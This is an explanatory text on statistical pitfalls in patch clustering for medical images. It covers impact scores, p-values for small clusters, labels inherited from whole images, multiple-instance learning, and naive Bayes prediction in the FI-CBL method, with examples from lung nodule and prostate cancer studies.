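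This assumes that malignant and benign patches in the new population are each distributed among the clusters as they were in the old one, which may well be false. For example, nodules found by screening could be smaller than those in patients with symptoms, so more of their patches would show only background. Changing the prior cannot correct for this, and the clinic would need its own labelled images to check for it.

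### The impact score

The impact score of Yamamoto and colleagues is the same formula with π set to 0.5. It gives the concept frequency a cluster would have if patients with and without recurrence supplied the same number of patches, and it exceeds 0.5 exactly when enrichment exceeds 1. K1 therefore scores below 0.5 in the lung data although most of its patches are malignant. Comparing plain frequencies with the base rate of 0.6, rather than with 0.5, would give the same classification.

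A reader who mistakes an impact score for a probability can overestimate the risk. In the prostate study, the odds of recurrence within a year were 79 to 763. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If patients have similar numbers of patches, about 48% of the patches in a cluster with that score would come from patients with recurrence. For a score of 0.6, the figure is 13%.

### Predicting the return of prostate cancer

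Yamamoto and colleagues studied men who had had their prostates removed at Nippon Medical School Hospital because of cancer. After the operation, a rising level of the blood protein PSA suggests that the cancer has returned. Recurrence was the only label the researchers used to score the clusters. They took the largest slide from each of 100 patients, and no pathologist marked the slides or checked that they contained cancer.

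The method used two autoencoders. One turned each patch of 128 × 128 pixels, taken at low magnification, into 2,048 numbers. K-means sorted these embeddings into 100 clusters, and each cluster received an impact score. The other autoencoder worked at high magnification, where the structure of cell nuclei is visible. A program divided the area of each patch into 1,296 small squares, and the autoencoder represented each square with 1,568 numbers. The method grouped the squares by which of these numbers was largest, without clustering, and scored each group in the same way as the clusters. Each patch therefore had two scores, that of its cluster and the average score of its squares. If one was above 0.5 and the other below, the program discarded the patch.

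To make predictions for the remaining 742 patients, the researchers counted the patches from each slide in each of the 100 clusters and averaged the counts over each patient's slides. They gave up to 50% more weight to clusters with scores far from 0.5, then fitted three standard prediction models to the weighted counts. For comparison, they used the Gleason score, which pathologists assign to prostate cancer based on how disordered its growth looks.

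The results are areas under the curve, or AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random patient with recurrence above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the AUC of the best of the three models in each case, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Prediction | Clusters | Gleason score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year, same hospital (742 patients) | 0.820 (0.766–0.873) | 0.744 (0.672–0.816) | 0.842 (0.788–0.896) |
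| Within 5 years, same hospital (742 patients) | 0.721 (0.672–0.769) | 0.695 (0.639–0.750) | 0.758 (0.710–0.806) |
| Within 1 year, two other hospitals (95 patients) | 0.845 (0.761–0.928) | 0.721 (0.552–0.889) | 0.884 (0.782–0.985) |

The clusters did better than the Gleason score in all three comparisons, and combining the two did better still. Even the weakest of the three models had an AUC of 0.801 for one-year recurrence at the same hospital and 0.810 at the others, so picking the best model does not explain the advantage. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because only about 40 of the 742 patients had a recurrence within a year and the intervals for the clusters and the Gleason score overlap. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, since both methods ranked the same patients. The results from the other hospitals are the most reassuring, because the researchers formed the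 clusters and fitted the models without any data from those hospitals.

An expert pathologist then examined the images nearest the cluster centres. Of the ten leading images in the recurrence group, eight showed cancer of Gleason pattern 4 or 5, which is usually aggressive. One showed bleeding, and one showed dense stroma (the connective tissue that supports an organ) without cancer cells. In the group without recurrence, eight images showed loose stroma without cancer cells, one showed the milder pattern 3, and one showed a cancer-free edge of the removed tissue.

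The match with the Gleason patterns is impressive because the autoencoders had no access to Gleason scores. The stroma features attracted more attention, and RIKEN's *Artificial intelligence identifies previously unknown features associated with cancer recurrence* (2019), a press release from the institute that led the study, describes them as unknown to experts.

Tumour size could explain at least some of the loose stroma result. The cluster likelihoods for a group of patients add to 1, so if tumours fill more of the slides from patients with recurrence, other tissue must fill less. Loose stroma would then have an impact score below 0.5 even if it had no effect on recurrence. Claudio Quiros and colleagues faced the same constraint when they described patients by the share of tissue in each cluster. Before fitting their prediction models, they replaced each share with the logarithm of its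 ratio to the patient's geometric mean share. This stops one share from falling merely because another has risen, but it does not remove the effect of tumour size. The dense stroma is harder to explain by tumour size, because it was more common in the patients with recurrence.

Stroma was less prominent in a later study, *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence* (Pinckaers, van Ipenburg and colleagues, 2022), which trained neural networks to predict the time to recurrence directly. Pinckaers and colleagues argue that Yamamoto's approach was limited in what it could discover because its deep learning was not trained on the outcome. They sorted patches into 15 clusters and ranked the clusters by the networks' predictions for the tissue samples that the patches came from. A pathologist who did not know the predictions examined 25 random patches per cluster.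 Clusters linked to early recurrence contained mainly pattern 4 and some pattern 5, and those linked to late recurrence contained mainly pattern 3. Stroma appeared mostly in clusters with intermediate predictions. But the study used small samples from the most aggressive part of each tumour and excluded samples without clear cancer, so it had little chance of finding a signal in stroma far from the tumour.

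### Whether a difference could be chance

All seven patches in K2 come from malignant images. If someone drew seven of the 40 patches at random, the probability that all would be malignant is 24/40 × 23/39 × 22/38 and so on down to 18/34, which comes to 0.019. For any cluster, the probability of drawing exactly k patches with value v is

C(n(v), k) × C(n − n(v), n(K) − k) / C(n, n(K))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding the probabilities for the observed count and all higher ones gives a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if the cluster had no connection with the concept.

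| Description | Count | Enrichment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 malignant | 7 of 7 | 1.67 | 0.019 |
| K3 benign | 4 of 5 | 2.00 | 0.073 |
| K2 spicules | 5 of 7 | 1.79 | 0.076 |
| K3 smooth | 2 of 5 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| K3 homogeneous | 5 of 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| K2 necrosis | 2 of 7 | 1.43 | 0.43 |

Neither a concept's frequency in a cluster nor its enrichment reliably indicates its p-value. Utkin and colleagues remark that K3 contains only patches with homogeneous nodules, but so would nearly a third of random draws of five patches. Necrosis in K2 looked more distinctive than "homogeneous" by enrichment, but its frequency there is not at all unusual for a random draw.

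Fisher's exact test performs the same calculation on a two-by-two table. *HistoAtlas* (2026) uses it to find genetic mutations that are unusually common in clusters of tumour images, and requires at least 20 observations and 5 mutated samples for each test. It also reports an odds ratio for each result. The odds ratio is the odds of the value inside the cluster divided by the odds outside, which for necrosis in K2 is (2/5) / (6/27) = 1.8. Like the likelihood ratio, it does not depend on the base rate.

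#### Many tests at once

The lung table has 21 cells, and an analyst who looks through all of them is likely to find something striking. With a cut-off of 0.019, pure noise would produce up to 0.4 false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024 here. No p-value in the table is close to being that low.

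Larger studies often use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m. All results up to and including that one count as discoveries. The lung data has no discoveries under this rule either. Claudio Quiros and colleagues applied the procedure to their growth patterns with a cut-off of 0.01.

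Very large data sets have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With 1,000 times as many patches in the same proportions, K1's 57% would differ from the base rate of 60% by about 18 standard errors, but K1 would still be a cluster of background. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) therefore tests 16,384 features of a protein model and keeps only those with a false discovery rate of at most 0.001, a log-odds ratio above 1, and activity in at least 5% of the proteins of interest. The same conditions would suit clusters, since they require a difference to be reliable, large and reasonably widespread.

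#### Patches from the same image

The hypergeometric calculation treats every patch as a separate draw, but patches from one image share their label and tend to look alike, so they often end up in the same cluster. The lung data contains 40 patches but only ten independent diagnoses.

A better test shuffles the labels by image. The clusters and each image's patches stay the same, while a program randomly reassigns the ten sets of labels to the ten images, recounts the table, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a count at least as high as the real one. Each set keeps an image's diagnosis, contour and inclusion together, so shuffling preserves the relationships between concepts.

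For K2, the p-value depends on how many images its seven patches came from, which cannot be determined from the published counts. Each image has four patches, so the five patches with spicules came from two, three or four images, and the two with necrosis came from one or two. There are 210 ways to assign six malignant labels to ten images. If the patches came from six images, only one of the 210 makes them all malignant, for a p-value of 0.005. If they came from three, 35 of the 210 do, and the p-value is 0.17. The figure of 0.019 could therefore be too high or far too low. No p-value for Diagnosis can be lower than 1/210, so even a perfect split of the ten images would not meet the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0024.

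Shuffling can also correct for the number of tests. The program records the highest correlation in the table for each shuffle, and the analyst checks how often it reaches the real maximum of 0.38. This accounts for cells that are not independent, such as those for malignant and benign, which mirror each other.

The same issue affects studies with far more data. Yamamoto and colleagues formed their clusters from roughly 877,000 patches, but these came from only 100 patients. If cluster membership has a correlation of even 0.01 between patches from the same slide, the average slide's 8,770 patches provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. A shuffle for that study would have only 100 recurrence labels to rearrange.

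Claudio Quiros and colleagues checked whether their clusters depended on a few patients. All but one of the 46 clusters contained tiles from at least 78 of the 452 patients, which is good evidence that the clusters represent recurring kinds of tissue. But their enrichment test treated each tile as an independent observation, and the growth-pattern annotations came from only 70 slides, so the p-values are probably too small.

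#### Intervals for small clusters

A confidence interval shows how imprecise a frequency is. For seven malignant patches out of seven, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the frequency x at which seven in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving x⁷ = 0.025 gives x = 0.59, so the interval is 59% to 100%, which just includes the base rate of 60%. The interval for spicules in K2 is 29% to 96%. The interval for malignant in K1 is narrower, at 37% to 76%, because K1 has four times as many patches as K2.

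These intervals again assume that patches are independent. If K2's patches came from six images and each image counted once, the lower limit would be 54%, and with three images it would be 29%. Analysts often handle repeated measurements by resampling whole images with replacement and recalculating the frequency each time. That method fails for K2 because K2 has no benign patches. Every resample that contains any of its patches gives 100%, so the interval would shrink to a single point even though K2 has the least data.

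## Labels that belong to the whole image, not to the clustered part

In the lung data, 10 of the 28 patches in K1 (36%) are labeled "spicules", although K1 contains only background. Utkin and colleagues copied each patch's label from the whole image because the labels of the patches themselves are unknown.

The gap can be much wider on microscope slides. *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides used to test whether programs can find breast cancer that has spread. One slide with a very small metastasis has 1,026 patches, of which 12 overlap the tumour. If every patch inherits the label "metastasis", the other 1,014 are mislabelled.

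Analysts often keep only some of a slide's patches to save computation, which can remove the tumour altogether. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 27 slides with very small metastases. A random sample of 128 patches from a slide included some tumour 52.6% of the time, while a sample of 128 neighbouring patches did so only 10.0% of the time. The samples without tumour would still inherit the slide's label, "metastasis".

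### Multiple-instance learning

In multiple-instance learning, groups of data, called bags, have labels, but their members, called instances, do not. The name goes back to drug research in the 1990s, which Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues describe in their survey, *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016). A molecule can fold into many shapes, and a laboratory can observe whether the molecule has an effect but not which shape produces it. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances. In the lung example, each image is a bag of four patches.

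Most early methods relied on what the survey calls the standard assumption, that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance and a negative bag contains none. The positive instances are called witnesses, and the witness rate is the proportion of instances in positive bags that are witnesses. It is 1.2% in the slide with 12 tumour patches. When the witness rate is close to 1, copying the bag's label to every instance mislabels few of them.

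### An upper limit on the true frequency

Suppose that v means "v is present somewhere in the image". Let m(v, K) be the number of patches in cluster K that actually show v. Each of these patches comes from an image in which v is present, so that image has the label v, and the patch is already among the n(v, K) patches that inherited it. Therefore m(v, K) ≤ n(v, K), and dividing both sides by the size of the cluster gives

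m(v, K) / n(K) ≤ p(v | K)

The inherited frequency can therefore be too high but never too low, provided that whoever labelled the images missed nothing. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to label a photograph of a house as a picture of flowers, even if it contains some. A cluster of flower patches could then have an inherited frequency lower than the true one.

The standard assumption also gives a lower limit, because every image with the label must have at least one patch that shows v. Four of the lung images have spicules. If K1 is all background, the spicules must appear in the other six patches from those images, five in K2 and one in K3. At least four of the six must show spicules, one for each image, and at most one of these is in K3, so at least three are in K2. The true frequency in K2 is then between 3/7 (43%) and 5/7 (71%).

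For values that mean absence, the inherited frequency is a lower limit on the true frequency among patches, not an upper one. If "homogeneous" means that a nodule has no necrosis anywhere, then no patch from a homogeneous image shows necrosis, but many patches from the other images don't show it either. In K1, 79% of patches inherit the label "homogeneous", but 100% are free of necrosis.

### Concepts that no single part can show

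The proof assumes that if a patch shows v, the image it comes from has the label v. That assumption fails when the label describes a relation among parts. Carbonneau and colleagues use the example of a beach, which needs both sand and water. A patch of sand could equally come from a desert, and a patch of water from the open sea. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) uses the same example to argue that labels for individual instances sometimes make no sense. If no patch can show a beach, "beach" has no true frequency among the patches, so we can't say that the frequency inherited from the image labels exceeds it.

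In the Gleason system for grading prostate cancer, the primary and secondary pattern labels describe the whole slide. Sugeta, Shiku and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weakly Supervised Instance-Level Gleason Pattern Estimation Using Primary and Secondary Labels* that the primary pattern is the most common one on the slide and the secondary pattern is the next most common. Suppose that 60% of the cancer on every slide is pattern 3 and 40% is pattern 4. In a cluster made only of pattern 4 patches, the label "primary pattern 4" would have a frequency of 0%. Someone who took that label to mean "shows pattern 4" would conclude that none of the patches show pattern 4, when all of them do.

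#### A cluster of sevens

One experiment by Utkin and colleagues lets us calculate the effect exactly. They combined handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, into images of four different digits, then cut each image into four patches with one digit each. Each image's labels record which digits it contains and which is the largest.

Suppose a cluster consists only of sevens. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten digits, and 84 of them include a 7. Of those 84, 28 also include an 8, and 35 have 7 as the largest digit. The other rows of the table follow the same way, assuming all combinations are equally common.

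| Label of the image | Base rate | Frequency in the cluster of sevens | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 7 | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Contains 8 (or any other given digit) | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Largest digit is 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 17% | 0% | 0 |
| Largest digit is 7 | 17% | 42% | 2.5 |
| Largest digit is 8 | 27% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Largest digit is 9 | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |

A third of the patches inherit the label "contains 8" from their full images, although none of the patches shows an 8. This frequency is below the base rate only because a 7 occupies one of the four places in each image, leaving three where an 8 could appear.

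"Largest digit is 7" rises from 17% to 42%, although no single patch can show that it is true. A 7 rules out smaller digits as the largest, but whether 7 is the largest depends on the other three patches. The 42% correctly describes the images and is useful for predicting the label of a new one, but it is wrong as a description of what the patches have in common.

Enrichment is 2.5 for both "contains 7" and "largest digit is 7", so the mistake can't be detected from it. The values are equal because exactly one in four patches from an image with either label is a seven. Correlation does differ between the labels, at 0.41 for "contains 7" and 0.22 for "largest digit is 7".

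Inherited labels give an upper limit on a concept's frequency in a cluster, but not on its enrichment. Only 10% of all patches show a 7, so the true enrichment in this cluster is 10, four times the inherited figure. The difference would be far greater for small tumours. If half of all slides had a metastasis and 1.2% of the patches on those slides contained tumour, a cluster of pure tumour patches would have an inherited enrichment of 2 and a true enrichment of about 170.

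### When the error averages out

In the digit images, the patches that don't show an 8 still inherit "contains 8" a third of the time, whichever other digit they show. The error is therefore the same in every cluster. Let t be the share of a cluster's patches that show v, and f the probability that a patch without v comes from an image with the label v. If f is the same for every kind of patch, then

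p(v | K) = t + (1 − t) × f

A cluster with no eights has a frequency of 33% for "contains 8", a cluster that is half eights has 67%, and a pure cluster of eights has 100%. The clusters are in the right order, and solving for t gives the true frequency:

t = [p(v | K) − f] / (1 − f)

The labels are wrong in only one direction, since every patch that shows v has the label. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) cites a 1998 proof by Blum and Kalai that multiple-instance learning reduces to learning with such one-sided errors if the instances in each bag are drawn independently from one distribution. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a related formula for the distribution of instances in a positive bag, θP₊ + (1 − θ)P₋, where θ is the witness rate, P₊ is the distribution of positive instances, and P₋ is the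 distribution of instances in negative bags. The formula therefore assumes that the instances in a positive bag that aren't positive have the same distribution as those in negative bags.

Real images often violate this assumption, and the lung data probably do too. Estimating f for spicules from the background cluster gives 10/28, or 0.36. With that value, the formula gives a true frequency of 56% in K2, or about four patches, which is plausible. But the inherited frequency in K3 is only 20%, so its true frequency would be negative. This could be chance, since K3 has only five patches. Another likely reason is that each nodule has only one contour, so a patch of smooth nodule is less likely than a patch of background to come from an image with spicules.

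The error is most misleading when something else in the image always accompanies the concept. Carbonneau and colleagues mention that bears tend to appear in photographs of nature. Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs show a bear in a forest, and the other 60 show neither. A cluster of forest patches then has a frequency of 100% for "bear", the same as a cluster of fur. More photographs of the same kind would make this result look more certain. Photographs of forests without bears would help. Adding 40, each with as many forest patches as the bear photographs, would reduce the frequency in the forest cluster to 50% and leave the fur cluster at 100%.

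In pathology, the feature that accompanies a label could be a stain or scanner used mainly for cancer patients, or it could be real tissue. Yamamoto and colleagues linked dense stroma without cancer cells to prostate cancer recurrence, but recurrence is a label for a patient and cannot be seen in a patch. The stroma might contribute to recurrence or merely tend to surround aggressive tumours, and counting inherited labels cannot show which.

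### Labelling the parts

The most direct remedy is for experts to label the patches, but a slide yields between about 950 and 35,000 of them in the four collections of animal and human tissue used in *Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols* (2026). Experts usually outline regions instead, and a program derives the patch labels from the outlines.

The rule for labelling a patch affects the counts. For two of those collections, a patch takes the class that covers most of its pixels. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026), a patch counts as tumour if at least 1% of its area overlaps the tumour outline. A patch that is 10% tumour would be negative under the first rule and positive under the second.

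Experts do sometimes label patches one by one. For *A Multi Center Breast FNAC Whole-Slide Cytology Dataset for AI-Assisted Patch-Wise Classification* (2026), a pathologist labelled 7,398 patches from breast cell samples and a senior colleague checked them. The pathologist first selected regions relevant to diagnosis, so the patches are not a random sample, and their base rates would be a poor guide to the base rates across whole slides.

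Starting from rough outlines and refining them automatically takes less work. *A Prototype-Guided Coarse Annotations Refining Approach for Whole Slide Images* (2025) matches each patch to the most similar of a set of prototypes, which act much like cluster centres. It then ranks the prototypes by how often they occur inside the outlines and uses the ranking to revise the labels. These labels could work well for training a classifier, but using them to describe the same clusters would be circular, because the method assigns labels partly by cluster.

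An expert can check a frequency by labelling a random sample of patches from the cluster. With 50 patches, each from a different image, the 95% margin of error is at most about 14 percentage points. For the 100 clusters of Yamamoto and colleagues, that means 5,000 labels, which is a lot of work but far less than labelling every patch.

Even accurate labels for parts of an image do not remove the influence of the background. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) use outlines of objects such as cars and buses to compute a vector for each photograph that separates the object from its surroundings. They note that these vectors also capture background bias. They decided against computing a separate vector for each object in a photograph, partly because that would require more expensive outlines.

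#### Overlapping patches

A concept may be visible in an image but cut in two by the edge of a patch. In an experiment with photographs of faces, Utkin and colleagues used 35 overlapping patches per image so that a whole feature would fit into at least one of them. If patches are P pixels wide and start every s pixels, at least one is certain to contain the full width of any object up to P − s pixels wide. Without overlap, s equals P and there is no such guarantee. If patches overlap by half, the guarantee covers objects up to half a patch wide, but overlapping in both dimensions requires about four times as many patches.

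Utkin and colleagues warn that their method can perform much worse when concepts differ greatly in size. They suggest overlapping patches as a possible solution but say this needs further study. The additional patches share pixels with their neighbours, so they add little independent evidence, and they still inherit their labels from the whole image. Larger patches would help with relations, since a patch with both sand and water can show a beach. If the patch is the whole image, the label is exact, but the clusters no longer show where the concept is.

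#### Inspecting central members

An expert can also look at the patches nearest a cluster's centre and apply one label to the whole cluster. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Deep-Learned Features from Breast Cancer Images*, built a tool for this and tested the approach on seven slides with 1.6 million patches. The cluster labels were correct for 85% of patches on average, when compared with regions that two experts had outlined.

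That is a good result for labelling perhaps a few dozen patches, but about one patch in seven still has the wrong label. An expert who sees only the central patches cannot tell which clusters contain the mislabelled ones. Random members, like those that Pinckaers and colleagues showed their pathologist, would better show how mixed a cluster is.

#### Estimating part labels with a model

Researchers use multiple-instance models to try to infer the missing patch labels from the label of each bag, here a slide. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) describes the common attention-based design, in which a network gives each patch a weight, averages the patch embeddings using these weights, and predicts the slide's label from the average. Researchers often interpret the highest-weighted patches as the tumour.

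Training rewards the model only for correct slide labels, so it does little to ensure that patches are classified correctly. A model can classify every positive slide correctly by finding one tumour patch on each, even if it misses the rest. Conversely, Carbonneau and colleagues note that a classifier mislabelling only 1% of the instances (here, patches) in every negative bag (slide) gets every negative bag wrong.

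Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, measured this problem on CT scans in which radiologists had labelled every slice. On chest scans with blood clots, the AUC for ranking slices with a clot above those without was 0.558 for standard attention, barely better than guessing, and 0.780 for a rule that ignored the images and favoured the middle of the scan. On head scans, a model that relied on the strongest slice features had an AUC of 0.888 for recognising scans with bleeding, but 0.286 for finding the right slices, which is worse than guessing.

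Harvey and colleagues then penalised attention weights that did not follow a bell curve along the scan. The AUC for chest slices rose to 0.866, almost as high as the 0.871 of a classifier trained on the slice labels. The improvement depends on affected slices being next to each other. Harvey and colleagues say that flat microscope slides would need a different assumption.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a high-weight patch of a microscope slide differs from normal tissue. The test compares the patch with a representative of the most similar normal patches, and corrects the p-value because the procedure chose both by their appearance. It requires a separate set of normal patches, and a significant difference could still be an artefact of staining.

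Sugeta and colleagues use the relation in the Gleason labels. Their model assigns a pattern to each cancerous patch and counts the patterns on the slide. They train it to make the most common pattern match the primary label and the next most common match the secondary one. On 79 test slides, its average F-measure across the three patterns and non-cancerous tissue was 0.743. A simpler model that averages the patch predictions reached 0.738, so most of the accuracy does not come from modelling the relation. The method also still needs some patch labels: they used ten slides with patch labels to adapt the model that separates cancer from other tissue, and nine more to choose the final version.

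## Predicting the concepts of a new image from its clusters

Utkin and colleagues can use labels inherited from whole images because they aim to label whole images. FI-CBL predicts the concept values of a new image using the counts from images that a doctor has already labelled. The new image's patches usually fall in several clusters, so the method has to combine evidence from all of them.

### From patches to a probability

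A program cuts up and encodes the new image in the same way as the training images, assigns each patch to the cluster it fits best, and counts the patches in each cluster. Suppose that k₁, k₂ and k₃ of the N patches are in K1, K2 and K3. If every patch of an image with value v falls in a cluster with probability p(K | v), independently of the other patches, the counts have a multinomial distribution:

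p(k₁, k₂, k₃ | v) = N! / (k₁! k₂! k₃!) × p(K1 | v)^k₁ × p(K2 | v)^k₂ × p(K3 | v)^k₃

Here N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the fraction at the front is the number of arrangements of the patches that give the same counts. FI-CBL multiplies this likelihood by the base rate of v, does the same for the other values of the concept, and divides each product by the sum of all the products. This gives a posterior probability for each value, which FI-CBL compares with a threshold.

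Utkin and colleagues work through an image with two patches in K1, none in K2 and two in K3.

| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of the counts | 6 × 0.75² × 0.25² = 0.2109 | 6 × 0.667² × 0.042² = 0.0046 |
| Base rate × likelihood | 0.0844 | 0.0028 |
| Posterior | 0.968 | 0.032 |

The factor of 6 is the same in both columns, so it cancels. K2 has no effect because the image has no patches there.

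The odds form of Bayes' rule shows more clearly which patches matter. The odds of benign start at 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Each patch in K1 multiplies them by 0.75/0.667 = 1.125, and each patch in K3 multiplies them by 0.25/0.042 = 6. The final odds are 0.67 × 1.125² × 6² = 30.4, or a probability of 0.968. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two patches in K3, and the factor of 6 depends on the only malignant training patch in that cluster. If one more malignant training patch had landed in K3 instead of K1, the factor would be 3 and the posterior 0.90.

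The same steps give a probability of 0.63 for a smooth contour, 0.32 for a grainy one and 0.05 for one with spicules. For Inclusion, they give homogeneous a probability of 1, because K3 contains no training patches from images with necrosis. The method makes a separate prediction for each concept.

This approach is older than concept-based learning. In 2004, Csurka, Dance and colleagues grouped descriptions of image patches into clusters and recognised objects from the cluster counts (*Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*). One of their two classifiers was naive Bayes, which combines evidence as FI-CBL does. Multinomial naive Bayes is standard for text, with documents in place of images and words in place of clusters. Researchers have studied it for decades, and FI-CBL shares its known weaknesses.

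### Values with no training patches in a cluster

Now suppose the new image has two patches in K1, one in K2 and one in K3. No benign training patch is in K2, so the likelihood of benign is zero and the method gives malignant a probability of 1. Other evidence cannot change this. An image with one patch in K2 and 34 in K3 would get the same result, although each patch in K3 favours benign by a factor of six. *Text classification and Naive Bayes* (2009), a textbook chapter, has an equivalent example. If "WTO" never occurs in the training documents about the United Kingdom, the sentence "Britain is a member of the WTO" has zero probability of being assigned to that topic.

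Utkin and colleagues avoid this by replacing a zero likelihood with a small number, ε. In the lung example, the diagnosis can depend on the value of ε.

| ε | Probability of malignant for the counts (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |

The prediction switches from malignant to benign when ε passes 0.058, and the training data cannot show whether ε should be above or below that value. Even if 1 in 16 benign patches (0.0625) truly fell in K2, there would be a 36% chance of finding none there in a sample of 16. A large ε also makes the likelihoods for benign add to noticeably more than 1. At ε = 0.1, the three likelihoods add to 1.1, and dividing them all by 1.1 would raise the probability of malignant from 0.37 to 0.46.

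The textbook's remedy is add-one smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to every count before calculating the likelihoods. For benign, the counts of 12, 0 and 4 become 13, 1 and 5, so the likelihood of K2 is 1/19 = 0.053. The counts for malignant become 17, 8 and 2. The image with a patch in K2 then has a 0.67 probability of being malignant. Smoothing also lowers the probability of benign in the published example from 0.968 to 0.91, which seems reasonable for a prediction based on ten training images. Unlike a fixed ε, the correction shrinks as the data grows. If none of 16,000 benign patches fell in K2, its smoothed likelihood would be about 0.00006.

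### Patches as independent evidence

The multinomial formula multiplies the likelihoods of the patches, which is valid only if the patches are independent given the concept value. Counting every patch in the published example twice would give counts of (4, 0, 4) and raise the probability of benign from 0.968 to 0.9993, even though it adds no information about the image. A doctor who required 99% certainty before ruling out cancer would then rule it out because of the duplicates alone.

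In an example from *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003), naive Bayes classifies a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times under San Francisco. The words "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, so naive Bayes counts each mention of the city as two pieces of evidence. An image feature can be counted twice in the same way if it extends across two patches or appears in two overlapping ones.

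Even weak evidence builds up in this way. Each background patch multiplies the odds of benign by only 1.125, so four background patches raise the probability of benign from the base rate of 0.40 to 0.52. With 35 background patches, the probability would be 0.98, although the image shows no nodule. If those patches formed a 5 × 7 grid and overlapped by half, 12 patches without overlap would cover the same area and give a probability of 0.73. Even that is probably too high, because neighbouring patches of background tend to look alike.

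Similarly, a word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur again. Rennie and colleagues fitted a multinomial distribution to a set of words with similar overall frequency. Under this model, the probability of such a word occurring nine times in a document was about 10⁻²¹, but the actual figure was about 10⁻⁴. To correct for this, they replace each count k with log(1 + k). In base 2, this leaves counts of 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks larger ones. The published lung example would then give 0.93 for benign, and counting every patch twice would raise this only to 0.98.

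Another remedy is to learn a weight for each piece of evidence. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each feature, as naive Bayes does, and then fit a logistic regression (a classifier that adds up weighted inputs) to these values. Naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight is 1. If every patch appeared twice, a weight of 0.5 would correct for the double counting. Learning the weights requires data, though. In simulations with 32 features, their method made fewer errors than naive Bayes when the training sets were large, but naive Bayes could still do better when they were small.

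Double counting is less harmful if an analyst only wants the most probable value. *Text classification and Naive Bayes* gives the example of a document whose true probability of belonging to a class is 0.6. Naive Bayes might estimate this at 0.99, but it would still choose the right class. FI-CBL's probabilities are therefore safer for ranking the values of a concept than for judging how certain each value is. If an analyst instead accepts values above a probability threshold, that threshold needs to be checked against labelled images left out of the counting.

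### Experiments against a concept bottleneck model

Utkin and colleagues compared FI-CBL with a concept bottleneck model, which bases its answer on estimated concept values. They varied the number of training images in three settings.

| Images | Set-up for FI-CBL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four handwritten digits from MNIST | 80 clusters, one digit per patch | FI-CBL better below about 5,000 training images |
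| Faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs | 256 clusters, 35 overlapping patches per image | FI-CBL better below about 4,000 training images |
| Single MNIST digits | Patches show parts of a digit | Bottleneck model mostly better |

One would expect naive Bayes to have an advantage with little data. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that, under certain assumptions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its lowest possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For logistic regression, it grows in proportion to the number of features. Naive Bayes therefore gets close to its best performance with fewer examples, but that performance is usually worse than the best logistic regression can reach, as Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan had shown for two classes in 2001.

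Zheng and colleagues also tested both classifiers on features from existing vision models. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in every setting. When the vision model had learned from labelled images, naive Bayes was more accurate than logistic regression with few examples and less accurate with many. The theorem does not strictly apply to a bottleneck model, which is a neural network rather than a logistic regression, but the digit and face experiments show the same pattern.

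The digit experiment shows why counting can succeed with so few images. A thousand images contain 4,000 patches, or an average of 50 per cluster. If a cluster held only sevens, all 50 would come from images labelled "contains 7", compared with about 40% expected by chance, a difference that is obvious without thousands of examples. FI-CBL also has an advantage because the program cuts each image exactly between the digits, while a network that receives the whole image has to learn where the digits are.

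#### What perfect clusters would allow

Suppose that every cluster contained a single digit. The cluster counts would then reveal exactly which four digits an image shows, but FI-CBL's probabilities would still be wrong. In images that contain a 7, one patch in four is a seven. Treating the patches as independent implies that (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of these images show no seven, although each shows exactly one. FI-CBL would therefore give an image with no seven a probability of 0.17 for "contains 7" instead of 0.

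The choice of ε matters more when there are many clusters. If the 80 clusters were divided equally among the digits, eight would be clusters of sevens, each holding 1/32 of the patches from images that contain a 7. For an image containing a 7, the predicted probability of "contains 7" would be only 0.47 with ε at 0.01, but 0.99 with ε at 0.0001. ε therefore has to be much smaller than a typical cluster's share of the patches.

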